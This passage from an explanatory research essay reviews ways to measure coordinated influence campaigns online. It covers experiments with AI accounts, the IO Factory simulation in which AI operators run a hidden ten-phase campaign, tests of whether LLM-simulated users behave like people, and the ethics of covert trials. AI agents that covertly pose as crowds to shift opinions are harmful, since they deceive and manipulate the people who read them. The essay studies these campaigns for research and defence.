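Comparing C with B measures the effect of one person saying more, and comparing D with C measures the effect of the apparent crowd. Comparing E with A measures social proof from a number, and comparing F with A measures the effect of visibility. Adding a version with both a visible score and a higher position would show whether these last two effects multiply. Participants would privately report their own opinion and estimate what others think, since a fake crowd could easily change one without the other.

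Researchers also have to decide how many people to put in each copy. With one person per copy, every participant is an independent observation, so the experiment is fairly cheap, but cascades can't happen because nobody can pass anything on. Copies of 25 people allow cascades, but each copy counts as one observation, so 100 observations require 2,500 people.

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) gave each participant a separate copy of the network. The 122 participants each spent ten minutes on a site resembling X, where 30 AI accounts had already debated universal basic income. The accounts were either moderate or hostile, and the feed was either balanced or tilted 70 to 30 towards one side. Participants found the hostile debates more emotional. Those debates also made group identity more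 prominent and contained less expressed uncertainty.

A tilted feed resembles what an operator with fake votes would want to create. But the experiment had only about 20 people in each of its six conditions, and it can't isolate the effect of fake consensus because it didn't vary how many accounts held a view separately from how often the feed showed that view.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) put an AI bot among real people. The bot argued for accurate beliefs, and participants tended to follow it and the human peers who agreed with it. A bot can therefore change whom people listen to as well as what they think. In the group with the bot, 51% said they had interacted with one, but so did 22% of the control group. Researchers who run experiments on fake crowds should ask participants whether they think they interacted with a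 bot, because people who suspect real neighbours of being bots may discount their views too.

Lee and Lee came closer to testing fake consensus. They varied how many of three AI agents disagreed with a participant, but they did this in a chat, not on a platform. None of these experiments with people compared copies of a platform that had a hidden coordinated group to copies that didn't.

### A simulated campaign with 10,000 users

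IO Factory, by Olejnik and colleagues, makes that comparison with simulated people. In each pair of runs, 10,000 AI "civilians" use an artificial social network. One run also has 1,000 AI operators and a hidden manager that coordinates them. The researchers ran 13 pairs for each of two campaigns and correctly treated each pair, not each civilian, as one observation.

The campaign has ten phases. The operators study the population, devise stories and set up accounts. They then publish posts, relay one another's material, join civilians' conversations and amplify what they have posted. Next, they stop posting while the material circulates. The manager reviews progress and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase before the final evaluation.

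| Aim of the campaign | Extra shift towards the aim (scale of 0 to 10) | Exposures that changed an opinion | Civilians' posts about the subject at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.13 | 29% | 1% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.13 | 34% | 3% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.34 | 90% | 43% |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but they depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the software calculates:

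change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × openness to change × repetition weight × speed of change for the topic × direction × confidence

The AI model Gemma 4 31B wrote the posts and also supplied the ratings of persuasiveness, direction and confidence. Given this rule, it would be surprising if 1,000 operators posting in one direction had no effect.

The rule also has no term for how many people seem to agree, so forty different complaints from one trusted account would move a civilian exactly as far as one complaint each from forty equally trusted accounts. Each time a civilian sees the same post again, it counts for less, by a factor the researchers choose. Because they build in this effect of repetition as an assumption, they can't use the simulation to discover whether one exists.

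The results also don't test agenda setting. Civilians wrote a lot about public institutions by the end, but the researchers didn't measure the subject's share in the runs without operators. They also kept the ratio at one operator for every ten civilians, so the results can't show whether there is a threshold in that ratio. Olejnik and colleagues say their figures don't estimate real-world persuasion. IO Factory is more useful for working out which records an investigator would need to trace a campaign from a post to its audience.

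### Do simulated users respond as people do?

A simulation could be more useful for measuring influence if its simulated users reacted like people. The best evidence that they can comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments that had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They remained accurate for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended, so memorised results don't explain the success.

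The model was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher could use it to choose which of twenty messages to test on people, but not to predict whether a campaign would swing an election.

Models seem to have more trouble with combinations of causes than with single causes. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. An experiment on whether repetition works better when it comes from several accounts would be testing for an interaction.

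Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the common practice of trusting a simulation if its answers look like people's answers. They used three fairly small models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods, but their errors about the effects of the messages were twice as large. Across countries, realism was barely related to accuracy about effects (a correlation of 0.10).

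The models did worst on behaviour. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11. Among one model's simulated people it was 0.39, and as high as 0.75 with some instructions. A study using such a simulation could easily miss the finding that the chatbots best at changing opinions weren't the best at getting petition signatures.

Simulated users may also be too easily swayed by a crowd. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 open models the profiles of 341 real participants and showed them the peer opinions those participants had seen. Eleven moved towards their peers more consistently than the people had, eight of them significantly so. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between how far an opinion was from those of peers and how much it changed was 0.44, compared with 0.32 for people.

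That model played every user in the simulated election campaign by Orlando and colleagues. It also did worst of six models in Pohl, Mehta and colleagues' *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), which matched simulated users with 391 British people who read Reddit comments. The other five models showed no significant overall bias in one direction when the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, but all six failed when they had to invent it. The simulated users also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

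This is a particular problem for long simulations. Even if researchers start with real opinions, the second round begins from the model's own output, and errors can accumulate. Pohl and colleagues call this **simulation drift**. In their test, newer and more capable models didn't always do better.

Getting the group's behaviour right isn't enough either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that AI agents can match how much human groups cooperate without matching how individuals behave. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most checked averages but fewer checked variety, which was usually too low. In the earlier example of ten residents withholding payment, the thresholds ran from zero to nine. If ten simulated residents all had the average threshold of 4.5, none of them would withhold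 payment.

A simulation of vote manipulation would have to predict likes, which is also hard. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026), Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues had 27 models predict how 1,511 Serbians reacted to social media posts. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 for likes and dislikes. A conventional program that learned from the words in the posts scored 0.36.

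For now, simulated users seem good enough to suggest experiments but not to replace them. The simulations overestimate some effects and underestimate others, so researchers can't correct the errors by halving every result.

### Learning from takedowns

When a platform removes an operator's accounts, it creates a natural comparison. Suppose forty accounts disappear from Paul's forum on a Tuesday. If complaints by real residents then fall more than in similar forums that had no such accounts, the accounts were probably encouraging residents to complain.

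This measures the effect of stopping a campaign, which may be smaller than the effect of starting one. Paul may not change his mind back when the comments disappear. The timing can also mislead, because platforms may act when a campaign is most active, and activity might have fallen anyway. A platform that finds operators in more communities than its staff can handle at once could remove them in random order, which would make the removals an experiment. It would have to justify the delay to the communities that came last.

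Outsiders can rarely measure influence across a network, because they would need to know which accounts the platform removed, what those accounts posted and voted for, and who saw the results. Eady and colleagues could study Russia's 2016 campaign only because Twitter had identified the accounts and the researchers had users' feeds. Olejnik and colleagues describe today's access to data as restricted and fragmented, and note that some signs of coordination become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. The posts may be gone by then, so a useful archive would have to save them before anyone knew they mattered.

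### What may researchers do to people who haven't agreed?

A covert trial on a real platform avoids the artificial setting, but it deceives people who haven't agreed to take part. The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView is an example of such a trial going badly. Spillover makes the ethical problem harder, because even if one user consents, their votes change the ranking that their neighbours in the network see. In an election, researchers couldn't undo the effect by telling everyone afterwards.

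*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* was far more cautious. Oda, Makovi and colleagues had ethical approval, avoided subjects such as politics and mental health, and gave people something pleasant, a Reddit award with a short message. Even so, they chose the reason for each award at random, so a user told "I like your clear reasoning and logic" hadn't necessarily reasoned well. They compared 2,442 cases across eight kinds of award and a control group.

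The awards didn't make people more active. They seemed to reduce activity when they came from the account labelled as a bot with a message saying the user had won a lottery, although the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. People often sent thanks, and more often to the account that looked human. The experiment suggests that users resist simple nudges, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to many covertly coordinated accounts arguing for a position. A trial that tested this would be much harder to justify.

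Platforms could reduce this conflict by removing influence instead of adding it. For example, they could ignore suspected fake votes in randomly chosen communities and compare what people see and think there with what people see and think in other communities. On a mock platform, researchers can tell everyone in advance that some accounts may be artificial and reveal afterwards which ones were, as Donkers and Ziegler did. The warning may make people more suspicious than usual, so the result would probably understate what a hidden operator could achieve.

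### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | Comparison | What to measure | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake consensus | The same comments from many accounts and from one | Private opinions and estimates of other people's, again some weeks later | A person alone in a copy, or a whole shared copy |
| Vote manipulation | Fake votes that change the score, the position or both | Number of readers, votes per reader and opinions | A copy of the platform |
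| Repetition | One claim shown different numbers of times over several weeks, by one account or several | Belief in the claim, compared with people who never saw it | A person |
| Committed minority | Groups with different shares of operator accounts | Whether the group switches, and whether it switches back once the accounts leave | A group |
| Agenda setting | Weeks or regions with and without a planted subject | Which problems people name without prompting | A week or a region |

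Repetition is the easiest of these forms of influence to test because it doesn't require a group, though Baum and colleagues' calculations suggest that a study of political messages would need tens of thousands of people. Testing the effect of a committed minority would take 2,500 people if the minority's share of the group were set at five levels, with 20 groups of 25 people at each level. Participants should start with an opinion they care about, unlike the players who were paid ten cents to name a face.

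Agenda setting is the hardest form of influence to test on a mock platform because the researchers choose the subject, as they do in the chatbot experiments. A study of AI accounts could instead randomise by week, as King, Schneer and White did, but it would also have to ask people what the town's biggest problem is before anyone mentions the meters.
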